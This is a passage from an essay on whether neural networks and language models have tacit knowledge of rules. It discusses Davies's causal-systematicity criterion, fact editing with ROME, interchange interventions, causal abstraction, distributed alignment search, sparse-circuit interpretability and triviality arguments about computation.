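Two small networks for this language show the difference. Each has an input unit for every word and an output unit for every person and property, so *Fa* should turn on the outputs for John and for baldness. The direct network has 20 connections, one from each word to the thing it stands for. The table network has 100 units in the middle, one for each sentence. Each middle unit receives a weight of 1 from its name and another from its predicate, and its threshold is 1.5, so it comes on only when both words are present. It then turns on the outputs for the person and property in its sentence.

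The networks agree on all 100 sentences, so any rules with perfect fidelity to one have perfect fidelity to the other. But cutting the connection from *a* to John in the direct network makes ten sentences go wrong, whereas removing one middle unit from the table network affects only one. Removing the input unit for *a* would spoil ten sentences in both, because neither network would receive the word. The loss of every sentence containing a word is therefore evidence for the structured theory only if the system can still recognise the word.

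The philosopher Martin Davies developed Evans's idea and applied it to neural networks. He defined tacit knowledge of a theory as a causal structure that mirrors the theory's derivational structure, the pattern of axioms used to derive each result. In the structured theory, the derivations for *Fa* and *Ga* both use the axiom for *a*. Tacit knowledge of this theory therefore requires a single mechanism, called a causal common factor, that helps produce the responses to both sentences.

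One way to write the requirement is to let D(*s*) be the set of axioms used in deriving the meaning of sentence *s*, and C(*s*) the set of internal components that take part in producing the response to *s*. There must then be a pairing *m*, which assigns a different component to each axiom, such that for every axiom A and every sentence *s*

A is in D(*s*) if and only if *m*(A) is in C(*s*)

The "if" half says that *m*(A) takes part only in sentences whose derivations use A. This matters because some components take part in everything. A computer's power supply contributes to the response to every sentence that contains *a*, but it also contributes to the other 90, so it can't be the component for *a*. It could still meet the condition for the principle of combination, which every derivation uses. The condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and the component must also contribute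 what the axiom describes. Swapping components, as in the example of *a* and *b*, is a way to check this.

Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense is stronger than conforming to a rule and weaker than storing it explicitly. A system conforms to a rule when its outputs agree with it. The table network conforms to the rule that *a* refers to John, as does anything else that gives the right answers. A system stores a rule explicitly when it contains symbols that state it, as in a program that looks up the line "*a* = John" in a database. The direct network contains no such symbols, but it has tacit knowledge of the rule because one connection plays the corresponding causal role in all ten cases.

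A description in terms of tacit knowledge leaves open much about how a system works. Peacocke (1986), in *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, placed such descriptions at "level 1.5", between two levels of a scheme by the neuroscientist David Marr. Level 1 specifies the function a system computes, and level 2 specifies the algorithm it uses. A level 1.5 description identifies the information the algorithm draws on. The direct and table networks are the same at level 1 but differ at level 1.5, since one draws on 20 facts about words and the other on 100 facts about sentences. Two systems that draw on the same 20 facts would differ only at level 2 if one looked up the name first and the other the predicate. Evidence of causal common factors can therefore support a rule account's claims about components without supporting its claims about the order of steps.

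### Davies's case against networks

Davies doubted that typical neural networks meet his three conditions for tacit knowledge of a rule. Budding (2025) sets out his argument in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* before replying to it. The first condition is that the system's inputs and outputs have meanings. The second is causal systematicity, which means that a single mechanism mediates between input and output in all the cases that share the relevant pattern. The third is that the inputs in those cases share a property that engages the mechanism. Davies calls this a syntactic property, meaning a physical property that determines an input's causal effects, not a grammatical one.

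Davies's argument depends on what Smolensky called the dimension shift, the move from symbols to patterns of activity spread over many units. A symbolic system uses the same symbol for coffee in "a cup of coffee" and "drinking coffee". In a network with distributed representations, the pattern for coffee varies with the context. Inputs involving coffee therefore share no common pattern, and nothing ensures that the same mechanism handles all of them. Without a shared syntactic property, there can be no strict common cause. Davies concluded that descriptions of networks as having tacit knowledge are only approximately true.

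The claim about context fits Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network better than it fits a transformer. In the past-tense network, the vowel in *came* switches on different units depending on the sounds on either side. A transformer starts with a fixed vector (a list of numbers) for each token, so the token for *coffee* enters the network in the same form every time, apart from a position signal that some models add. Context changes the vector only when the attention layers bring in information from other positions. So repeated uses of a word share an item in a transformer's input, but their vectors are no longer identical in later layers.

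The argument's next step, which infers from the varying patterns that they share no property, is weaker. Suppose a network represents coffee with three units, whose activations are 1-1-0 in one context, 1-0-1 in another and 0-1-1 in a third. None of these units is on in all three contexts. But a later unit that receives input from each of them with a weight of 1, and has a threshold of 1.5, will come on in all three contexts and stay off if fewer than two of the units are on. It could be a common cause of everything the network does in response to coffee.

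Davies's definition requires only that a syntactic property be a physical property that determines the input's effects. "At least two of these three units are on" meets that requirement, though Davies could reply that it is too complicated to count as syntactic. If he required an identical pattern instead, the example would show that a common cause can exist without a syntactic property. The argument therefore fails for this network on either reading.

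Schröder made a related criticism in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought* (1998). Davies had also argued that causally systematic thinking requires a language of thought, an inner code in which thoughts are built out of symbols. Schröder replied that Davies's notion of a syntactic property is too weak to support this conclusion about the input states. He also held that Davies's argument for the systematicity of thought begs the question.

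Davies's conclusion has more force when the varying parts of a pattern have effects of their own. Suppose the three units for coffee also connect directly to the output, bypassing the later unit. The response then has one cause that is the same in every context and others that vary. The claim that one cause lies behind every case is nearly true if an output unit gets nine-tenths of its total input from the later unit, and mostly false if it gets a fifth. So the dimension shift doesn't prove that distributed networks lack common causes, but it explains why a network might have them only to some degree. The past-tense network has no layer in which a later unit could collect the varying patterns, and each verb switches on its ending through its own selection of weights.

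*Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) contrasts two accounts of how much rules explain when a network fits them only approximately. On the standard account, due to Smolensky, the classical rules describe an idealised part of the network's behaviour, but the network's tacit knowledge of them doesn't explain that behaviour. On what the paper calls a "rogue" account, there are two systems, or two aspects of one system, and one of them embodies the rules. A rule account could then be exactly true of one part of a network while the outputs of the whole network fit it only roughly. The shared unit for coffee, with other connections bypassing it, is a small example.

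### Distributed networks and look-up tables

Schröder also objected that Davies's criterion groups distributed networks with look-up tables. The criterion requires a rule to have its own mechanism, which handles all the cases the rule covers. A look-up table has no such mechanism because every case has its own entry, and a distributed network may lack one because the same weights take part in cases that fall under many different rules.

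It seems wrong to treat a lookup table and a distributed network as equivalent. Adding an entry to a table doesn't affect the others, but changing a distributed network's weights for one case often changes its response to similar cases. Rumelhart and McClelland's toy network could handle all 18 pairs of the rule of 78 only because the pairs shared weights. If a criterion for having a rule doesn't distinguish this network from a list of 18 pairs, it misses something important about how the network works.

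Schröder therefore proposed a modified account of causal systematicity, which he linked to the idea that one underlying structure can support several dispositions. For example, copper's free electrons explain why it conducts both electricity and heat. Similarly, a single set of weights could support dispositions that correspond to several rules, without a separate part for each.

This repair distinguishes distributed networks from tables, but it may make tacit knowledge too easy to have. If the whole set of weights can count as the basis for any rule that fits the outputs, then two equivalent sets of rules will have the same basis, and Quine's question about which one the network uses will have no answer. To avoid this, one would have to show that different aspects of the weights have different causal roles. Schröder thinks that a single implicit rule could be psychologically real without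 being causally effective, but such a rule wouldn't belong in a faithful rule account.

### Nearness in place of a shared symbol

Budding accepts that language models lack identical patterns for inputs with similar meanings, but argues that they don't need them. She replaces Davies's syntactic condition with a weaker one. The network must map inputs with similar meanings to nearby regions of its vector space, so that it can recognise them as similar and process them by the same mechanism. She credits this mapping to the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors and tends to give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. She argues that this makes the network more likely to process similar inputs in similar ways.

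Nearness is a property that varying patterns can share, which is what the coffee example needed. A later unit can respond to everything in a region of the space even if no two inputs land on the same point. But similar contexts don't guarantee similar meanings. *Hot* and *cold* appear in many of the same sentences, as do the names of different landmarks. A model has to associate the Eiffel Tower with Paris and the Brandenburg Gate with Berlin, however close their vectors are. The condition is useful only if the boundaries between the network's mechanisms fall in the right places, and we can't infer that from distances alone.

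The embedding layer also handles one token at a time. It can place *big* near *large*, but "the Eiffel Tower is located in" and "to see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" are paraphrases because of how their words combine. A model can place whole statements like these near each other only in later layers, after attention has combined some information across tokens. Budding keeps Davies's requirement of causal systematicity, so she doesn't claim that nearness is sufficient for tacit knowledge. Her evidence for causal systematicity comes from experiments in which researchers change a fact inside a language model.

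### What fact editing shows

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find where GPT models store facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They corrupted a model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. This procedure, called causal tracing, identified layers in the middle of the network that process each position separately. They suggested that these layers work as a memory in which a vector for the subject is the key and the layer's output is a value that represents some of the subject's properties.

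They then edited the memory with a method known as ROME, for rank-one model editing. Suppose that a layer multiplies a key *k* by a table of weights W, which gives the value W*k*. To give the key *k*\* a new value *v*\*, ROME changes the weights to

W′ = W + (*v*\* − W*k*\*) *u*ᵀ,  where *u*ᵀ*k*\* = 1

Here *u* is a vector, and *u*ᵀ*k* is the single number that results from multiplying *u* and *k* entry by entry and adding up the products. With the new weights, *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. Any other key *k* gives

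W′*k* = W*k* + (*u*ᵀ*k*)(*v*\* − W*k*\*)

So *u*ᵀ*k* determines how much of the change spreads to another key. If it is 0.9 for a paraphrase's key, the value for that key moves by 90 per cent of the full change. If it is 0.05 for the Brandenburg Gate's key, the value moves by only 5 per cent. A network can therefore treat similar inputs alike without an identical pattern in each, as Budding's condition requires.

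An edit that reached a causal common factor should affect every statement of the fact and nothing else. Meng and colleagues used two measures that correspond to these predictions. Generalisation is whether the change carries over to paraphrases, and specificity is whether unrelated answers stay the same. A strictly systematic network would score 100 per cent on both. Budding reports that generalisation was high and specificity relatively high, but neither was perfect. She also cites a model that was edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin and then described walking past the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. She takes these results as preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. The imperfect scores might mean that some edits missed the common factor, or that the common factors for different facts overlap.

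However, an edit can create a common cause as well as reveal one. In the table network, a researcher could add a strong positive connection from *a* to Harry and a strong negative one from *a* to John. All ten sentences containing *a* would then be about Harry, and the other 90 would stay the same. This edit would score 100 per cent on both measures, even though the ten sentences had no common cause beforehand. Similarly, if an edit to a language model spreads to paraphrases, this shows that the paraphrases have similar keys at the edited layer, but not that the layer was responsible for the original answers.

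Peter Hase and colleagues gave this worry some support in 2023, when they repeated the experiments and found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places Meng and colleagues had chosen. The place where causal tracing seems to locate a fact is therefore a poor guide to where an edit will succeed. Budding acknowledges that tracing may not reliably locate common factors. She suggests that a fact may be spread over several layers, or that several layers may do similar work. An edit in one layer may also override an answer that the model has put together elsewhere. Hase and colleagues' results don't rule out a common cause for each fact, but they mean that a successful edit is weak evidence of having found it.

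Even if each fact had a single cause behind all its paraphrases, the model might still store its facts as an unstructured list, just as the list theory has one axiom for each sentence. Evans preferred the structured theory because its states take part in sentences with different meanings, not just different wordings of the same sentence. A comparable test for a language model would use a general rule, such as "anything in a city is in that city's country". After an edit that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a model that applies this rule should also place the tower in Italy, but one that stores the tower's city and country as separate facts could still give its country as France.

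## Testing whether parts of a network carry out the steps of a rule

Editing a network's weights can create the cause that a researcher is looking for. Researchers can reduce this risk by changing only the network's activity while it processes an input. Suppose a rule account includes an intermediate step, such as adding two numbers before adding a third. The researcher replaces the intermediate result in the network with a different one and checks whether the output changes as the rule account predicts. This tests for matching components and matching intermediate states at once, because the researcher has to specify which part of the network holds the intermediate result.

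### Decoding a variable doesn't show that the network uses it

An easier method is to look for the intermediate result without changing anything. Researchers train a probe, a small model that tries to predict the value of a variable, such as the sum of the first two numbers, from the activations of some part of the network. If the probe does well on new inputs, those activations carry information about the variable, but the network may not use that information.

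Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, prove this with a tiny network that adds three digits *x*, *y* and *z*. It has three hidden units, with activations

*h*₁ = *x* + *y*,  *h*₂ = *x* + *y* + *z*,  *h*₃ = *z*

The output unit has a weight of 1 from *h*₂ and 0 from the other two hidden units. A probe could read *x* + *y* off the first hidden unit and *z* off the third without error, which would suggest that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third. But neither of those units affects the output, and the network adds all three numbers in one step.

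Suppose someone sets the output weights on *h*₁ and *h*₃ to 1 and the weight on *h*₂ to 0. The new network does add *z* to the sum of the first two numbers. Because only the output weights have changed, the hidden units have the same activations as before on every input, so any probe of those units will give the same result for both networks.

### Swapping an intermediate result

An experiment can tell the two networks apart. The researcher runs a network on a base input, 1, 2, 3, and gets 6. The researcher then runs it on a source input, 4, 5, 6, and records the activation of *h*₁, which is 9. Finally, the researcher reruns the base input with *h*₁ set to 9 and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. If *h*₁ holds the sum of the first two numbers, and the network then adds the third, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

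The second network does output 12. The first still outputs 6, because nothing depends on *h*₁. Swapping *h*₂ in the first network doesn't support the rule account either, since it changes the output to 15, the answer for the source input.

This procedure is an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. Let H be the rule account, S one of its intermediate variables, N the network, and L the location where S is supposed to be. Write H(*b*; S ← *s*) for the rule account's output on base input *b* when S takes the value it would have on source input *s*, and N(*b*; L ← *s*) for the network's output after the corresponding swap. The rule account passes if

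H(*b*; S ← *s*) = N(*b*; L ← *s*)

for every base and source. There are 1,000 possible inputs of three digits, which makes a million swaps. An advantage of the method is that the researcher doesn't have to guess which activation stands for a sum of 9, because the network itself supplies that activation when it processes 4, 5, 6.

One successful swap is weak evidence for the rule account, because an account on which the network adds the last two numbers first also predicts 12 in this example, since 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. If the source is changed to 4, 5, 7, the rule account still predicts 12, but the other account predicts 13. A successful swap doesn't support the rule account if that account predicts no change in the output, because a unit that does nothing would also pass. This happens when the source is 2, 1, 6, because its first two numbers have the same sum as those of the base. Geiger, Lu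 and colleagues call a swap "impactful" if the rule account predicts that it will change the output.

### Alignment maps and causal abstraction

The general theory treats both the network and the rule-based description as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. In a network, the variables are activations. An intervention fixes some variables at chosen values and lets the mechanisms compute the rest.

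An alignment map connects the two models. In the simplest kind, it gives each variable X in the rule account its own set of network units, Π*ₓ*, and a function τ*ₓ* that translates the activations of those units into a value of X. No unit belongs to more than one set, and some may belong to none. Write τ for all these translations together. The rule account is a causal abstraction of the network under this map if

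τ(N*ᵢ*(*x*)) = H_τ(*i*)(τ(*x*))

for every input *x* and every intervention *i* that the map can translate. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, lets it run, and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the input and the intervention first, then runs the rule account. The two procedures have to give the same answer. Fidelity requires the network and the rules to agree about what happens on each input, whereas causal abstraction also requires them to agree about what would happen if an intermediate result were different.

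Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose this relation as an account of what it takes for any physical system to implement a computation. They illustrate it with a network that has four inputs, each 0 or 1. They chose its weights by hand, so they know which procedure it carries out. The procedure checks whether the first two inputs match and whether the last two match, then compares the two results. In the first hidden layer, four units compute *x*₁ − *x*₂, *x*₂ − *x*₁, *x*₃ − *x*₄ and *x*₄ − *x*₃, replacing any negative result with 0. The first two units are both 0 if the first two inputs match; otherwise, one is 1 and the other is 0. The alignment map therefore sets "the first pair matches" to true when these two units are equal and to false when they differ.

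The units also carry information that the procedure ignores. When the first two inputs differ, the activations 1-0 and 0-1 show which input was on. But the next layer uses only the sum of the two units, so which input was on doesn't affect the answer. No step of the procedure corresponds to that layer. A faithful rule account can omit much of what a network does, as long as the omitted details don't change the effects that the account describes.

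Causal abstraction therefore tests what a causal common factor contributes, as well as whether it takes part in every case.

### Variables spread over many units

Giving each variable its own set of units won't work if each unit helps to store several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can make a correct rule account look wrong. Their example is a network that answers "true" only if both its inputs are true (1 for true, 0 for false). It has two hidden units,

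*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂,  *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

and answers "true" when *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs.

Suppose a researcher aligns *h*₁ with the first input and *h*₂ with the second. The base input is 0, 1 and the source input is 1, 1. Swapping in the first value from the source should make both values true, so under the rule the output should be "true". But *h*₁ is 0.60 on the source and *h*₂ is 0.94 on the base. Their sum is 1.54, and the network outputs "false".

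The fault lies in the alignment map. The weights rotate the point (*x*₁, *x*₂) by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit holds a mixture of the two inputs. Rotating the hidden activations back by 20 degrees recovers *x*₁ and *x*₂ as separate coordinates. If the researcher swaps the first coordinate and then reapplies the original rotation, the hidden units take the values 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the network answers "true". Every swap works with this alignment.

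In a larger network, the researcher swaps activity along a few chosen directions instead of in chosen units. If **h***ᵦ* and **h***ₛ* are the activations of a layer on the base and the source, the new activations are

**h**\* = **h***ᵦ* + Rᵀ(R**h***ₛ* − R**h***ᵦ*)

R is a matrix with one row for each chosen direction, and the directions are all at right angles to each other. The formula replaces the base's values along those directions with the source's and leaves the rest of the activity unchanged. Like nearness, position along one of these directions is a property that different patterns can share.

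Nobody could find the right directions in a large layer by hand, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed distributed alignment search. It starts with a rotation, performs many swaps, and measures how far the network's outputs are from the rule account's predictions. It then adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher still has to choose a layer and how many directions to use, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which concerns the language model Alpaca, describes a version that also learns the number of directions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this general strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then searches for it in the network.

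The result of the search is a score called interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (number of swaps after which the network gives the predicted output) / (number of swaps tested)

Researchers can also use the same measure of error to train networks to carry out the steps of a known algorithm. In interchange intervention training, they fix the alignment in advance and adjust the network's weights until the swaps work. Like the hand-wired networks, a network trained successfully this way is a positive control. If a search fails to find the algorithm there, researchers have reason to doubt the search.

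### Equality and entailment

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tried their search on a network that nobody had built to contain an algorithm. The network received four objects, each represented by a random vector, and had to output "true" if the first two and the last two were both matching pairs or both non-matching pairs, and "false" otherwise. For example, A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are "true", but A, B, C, C is "false". The network learned to do this perfectly, even with vectors that weren't in its training data.

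The obvious procedure is to check each pair and then compare the results. The researchers tested it against two other procedures that also give the right answer on every input. One has only the first pair's result as an intermediate variable. The other has only the identity of the first object, so all the computation happens in the last step. The table gives the best accuracies for the first hidden layer when each variable could occupy half of the layer's dimensions. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

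| Intermediate variables in the rule account | Layer of 16 units | Layer of 32 units |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 99% |
| Whether the first pair matches | 90% | 99% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 49% |

A network that checks both pairs also checks the first pair. The second account is therefore an incomplete version of the first, and the high scores in the second row don't count against the first account. The identity account is a competing explanation, and it did no better than chance.

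Spreading the variables over many units was essential. When the researchers searched only groups of individual units, the two-pair account scored at most 60 per cent. In the second hidden layer, its best score fell to 67 per cent even with the learned rotation, probably because the network had already begun to combine the two results.

A flexible search might also have been able to make any network give the predicted answers. As a check, the researchers ran it on networks with random weights, which performed the task at chance. The search couldn't raise the accuracy in small random networks, but it could in those whose hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than the input, because they had more random structure to search through. Its failure in the small random networks makes the result for the small trained network more convincing. However, the scores in the table are the best of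 three runs, and they come from the same swaps that the researchers used to fit the rotation.

The second experiment used BERT, a language model that the researchers had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails that he is talking to someone in a car. Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so "the people are not playing sitars" doesn't entail that they are not playing instruments. A short program solves the task by finding the relation between the two words that differ and reversing it if the sentences contain a negation.

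In the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, the search found an alignment with this program that scored 100 per cent. But the researchers could then split the activity aligned with the relation between the words into one part for the first word and one for the second, with 98 per cent accuracy. That activity therefore largely encoded the two words rather than a judgement that *taxi* entails *car*. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, which is why the program could pass every test. In the equality network, the same check scored only 51 per cent, so that network had stored the result of the comparison and not just the objects.

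A perfect score therefore doesn't guarantee that the network has completed a step by the layer in question. It may have only gathered the inputs the step needs, with later layers doing the computation.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues had earlier tested a more complicated rule account. Their sentences contained several quantifiers, as in "every baker eats no bread", which contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A logical procedure finds the relation between two such sentences by first relating their matching words, then their matching phrases, and so on up to the whole sentences. BERT answered 88.5 per cent of the test questions correctly, compared with 46.3 per cent for an older kind of recurrent network.

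The researchers took 1,000 sentence pairs and tested each intermediate step of the procedure separately, making up to a million swaps for each location. They didn't expect a perfect match, so they looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap between members worked. For almost every step, they found a sizeable group for BERT and a much smaller one for the recurrent network. BERT's internal states therefore matched the procedure better, and BERT was also more accurate.

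Probes on the same model could decode the relation between the grammatical objects of the two sentences from nearly every location tested, but the swaps identified only a few of those locations. The best one was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of an adjective.

### Circuits in sparse networks

Researchers can also train a network whose parts are easier to separate, rather than search for a rotation that separates them afterward. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training small transformers on Python code and forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit could affect only a few others. Unlike the designers of RuleNet, they didn't build the networks to hold rules of any particular form.

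They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For every task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could still do the task when they froze every other unit at its average activation. At any given level of task performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones they found in ordinary networks that predicted code about equally well.

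One task was to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. In an early layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Where the string has to end, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there. The network then outputs the matching mark. This is close to the rule "close the string with the type of mark that opened it", in which the type of mark is a variable, and a separate neuron represents that variable.

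Gao and colleagues tested whether their circuits were sufficient by freezing the rest of the network, and found that the circuits still did the task. They tested whether the circuits were necessary by freezing only the circuit, and found that performance became much worse. These tests identify which units matter but not what each one does. For three of the circuits, the researchers also tested their descriptions of individual nodes by swapping activations, as in an interchange intervention.

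The circuit for counting brackets decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A unit responds to each opening bracket, an attention head averages the unit's activity over all the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose that an opening bracket contributes 1 and every other token contributes 0. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens average 0.1, but two among 100 tokens average only 0.02, which is less than the 0.05 from a single bracket among 20. So if the averaging account is right, the network should misclassify a long nested list as flat, an error we would not predict if we described the network simply as counting how deeply lists are nested.

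The predicted error on long lists appeared in the complete network as well as the isolated circuit, and even in ordinary networks of similar ability. The researchers could also make the network close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. "Count the depth" gives the right output on most lists, but it is only a heuristic account of this network. The averaging account predicts the cases in which counting fails.

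Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits aren't fully faithful by a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. The standard requires any two activations with the same supposed meaning to be interchangeable, which was true for only some of the tasks. It also requires the units outside the circuit to be replaceable with any activation they have on ordinary text, which was a much harder test for the circuits than freezing those units at their averages. If a circuit works only when the other units stay at their averages, it leaves out something about how the network normally does the task. The researchers also picked the three circuits they interpreted by hand because those circuits looked simple.

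Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, so the researchers don't expect to build frontier models this way. In preliminary work on connecting the two kinds, they trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with maps that translate each network's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary network became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on when a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse networks can be explained one at a time, a far larger share than in an ordinary network.

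### Partial success and combined accounts

Most rule accounts of trained networks pass some swaps and fail others. The theory handles this with approximate causal abstraction. The researcher chooses a measure of similarity between the network's result and the rule account's, a probability distribution P over interventions, and a way of combining the results into one number. If the combined number is an average, the error is

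error = 1 − average over *i* drawn from P of similarity(τ(N*ᵢ*(*x*)), H_τ(*i*)(τ(*x*)))

When similarity is 1 for identical outputs and 0 for different ones, the average error is 1 minus the interchange intervention accuracy. This measure treats outputs of 13 and 30 as equally wrong when the predicted sum is 12. Other choices of similarity measure can give different results, and so can using the worst case instead of the average. In the worst case, a single failed swap would give an error of 1.

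In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) applied the addition example to a real language model, with partial success. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10 until it made no errors, then used distributed alignment search to test several accounts of each layer. In the first four layers, they could find each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the total was left. In the layers between, the account in which the network has added the first two numbers did better than the accounts with other pairs, but none was fully accurate. The first pair probably had an advantage because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it can use the first number when it processes the second but can't yet use the third.

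One account scored 100 per cent in every layer. Its only intermediate variable is the sum of all three numbers, so it implies merely that the layer contains whatever determines the answer. Pîslar and colleagues call it trivial. Because an account can be made more accurate by weakening its claims, they also measure strength, the share of inputs for which an account includes a non-trivial intermediate step.

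They propose combining several accounts, using each for the inputs where it works best. For example, the network might add the first two numbers first when *x* is at most 3, add the last two first when *x* is between 4 and 6, and add all three at once when *x* is larger. To find such a division, the researchers test every pair of inputs under every account. They then build the largest group of inputs they can for one account without letting its accuracy fall below a set level, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest. They assign inputs that fit no other account to the trivial one.

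They also tested this on a logic task with 64 possible inputs, such as "not (not X and Y)", where X and Y are each true or false. A network could evaluate the brackets and then apply the outer "not", or it could move the outer "not" inside to get "X or not Y". In layer 10, no single account they compared was perfectly accurate on more than about half of the inputs. One combined account was perfectly accurate on 75 per cent of them and another on 88 per cent.

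These combined accounts may correctly describe a network that treats different inputs differently, but their flexibility also makes it easier for them to fit the results. The method returns a list of inputs for each account without giving a reason why the network would treat those inputs alike, and it tests each account only with swaps between inputs in the same group. The evidence that the network switches between procedures would be much stronger if the groups matched a simple condition, such as whether the formula contains an outer "not", and the same condition predicted the results for new inputs.

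### What a score of 85 per cent means

Suppose a rule account has an interchange intervention accuracy of 85 per cent. If the researcher chose the swaps at random and kept them separate from those used to find the alignment, about 85 per cent of further swaps chosen the same way should also give the predicted output. Whether that is a good result depends on how many of the swaps were impactful, meaning that the rule account predicted a changed output. In a task with yes-or-no answers, the account may predict no change for half of the swaps. A part of the network that does nothing would then score 50 per cent, and a score of 85 per cent could mean that only 70 per cent of the impactful swaps worked.

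The score of 85 per cent is a share of swaps, and each swap involves two inputs, so it is not the share of inputs on which the network follows the rule. If swaps succeed exactly when both inputs belong to a certain group, that group must contain about 92 per cent of inputs (0.92² ≈ 0.85). But if the failures are scattered at random among the swaps between 1,000 inputs, the largest group in which every swap works will probably have fewer than 30 members. In the logic task, for example, every account that Pîslar and colleagues compared could cover all 64 inputs if they accepted an accuracy of 80 per cent, but the single accounts were perfect on only about half of the inputs at best. The failed swaps are worth examining because a pattern among them may suggest a better rule account.

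The missing 15 per cent might come from the test rather than from an error in the rule account. The search may have missed the best alignment, as in the network with the 20-degree rotation. Combining parts of two states can also create activity that no real input produces, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines. The network's response to such activity may reveal little about how it normally works.

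A score can also be too high, because a more flexible alignment map makes it easier to get the predicted outputs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies of over 80 per cent in untrained networks with random weights, using maps much more flexible than rotations. An accuracy of 85 per cent with such a map would be very weak evidence for a rule account. The same accuracy would be much stronger evidence if the researcher had used only rotations, and if the same search scored about 50 per cent both on an untrained network and for a rival account of the trained one.

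## When almost any rule system can be mapped onto a network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues could get high scores from untrained networks because their alignment maps were so flexible. Philosophers met the same problem decades earlier, when they asked what makes a physical object a computer. If any mapping from an object's states to a program's steps is allowed, almost any object counts as running almost any program.

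### Triviality arguments

According to an early theory, a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the transitions correspond. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this theory makes computation trivial.

Suppose a stone in the sun warms from 10 to 13 degrees, and a simple program alternates between two states, A and B. If 10 and 12 degrees stand for A, and 11 and 13 stand for B, each one-degree rise in the stone's temperature matches a change in the program's state. The same kind of mapping works for any sequence of states, including those a word processor goes through while someone types.

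David Chalmers replied that a mapping must also support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. If pressing a different key would have put the word processor into state C, doing the corresponding thing to the stone should bring it to a temperature that stands for C, but the stone just goes on warming. Chalmers also required a program's states to have components, each realised in its own part of the system, with the right causal relations among the parts.

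The requirement about parts is needed because a mapping can easily satisfy counterfactuals about inputs. Suppose a recorder attached to the stone stores every key press. Each sequence of key presses leaves a different recording, so one can map the word processor's state C to the set of recordings of key presses that would put it in that state. This mapping works whichever keys anyone presses, even though the recorder only stores them.

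Causal abstraction seems to meet both requirements, since it assigns each variable its own part of the network and tests the variable by intervention. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that philosophers generally assumed these requirements would defeat the triviality arguments. But trained networks spread their variables over many units, so researchers let the alignment map mix the activations before dividing them into parts. A layer that keeps a complete record of its input then resembles the stone's recorder, and researchers can find any variable in it with a flexible enough map.

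### A map that does all the work

A simple example is a network that classifies whole numbers from 1 to 4 as low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). One hidden unit holds the number, and the network outputs "high" if that unit is above 2.5. A second hidden unit stays at 0 and doesn't affect the output.

One perverse rule account of this network first records whether the number is odd or even. It then checks whether the number is above 2.5, but reverses the answer if the recorded parity is wrong for that number. The recorded parity is always right in normal operation, so the account gives the correct answer for all four inputs. It also makes predictions about interchange interventions. With 1 as the base input and 2 as the source, the recorded parity becomes "even", which is wrong for 1, so the answer should change from "low" to "high".

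The network ignores parity, so the account ought to fail this test. With the following alignment map, it passes.

| Number | Recorded parity | First hidden unit | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | odd | 1 | low |
| 2 | even | 2 | low |
| 3 | odd | 3 | high |
| 4 | even | 4 | high |
| 1 | even | 5 | high |
| 2 | odd | 6 | high |
| 3 | even | −1 | low |
| 4 | odd | −2 | low |

The upper four rows show the network's normal states. The lower four show states that occur only in swaps, and the map assigns each one an activation that produces the output the rule account predicts. To swap in the parity of 2 when the input is 1, the researcher translates the activation 1 into "1, odd", changes this to "1, even", and translates it back into an activation of 5. The network then outputs "high". All 16 possible swaps succeed, and one can extend the map to every other state of the layer while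 keeping it reversible.
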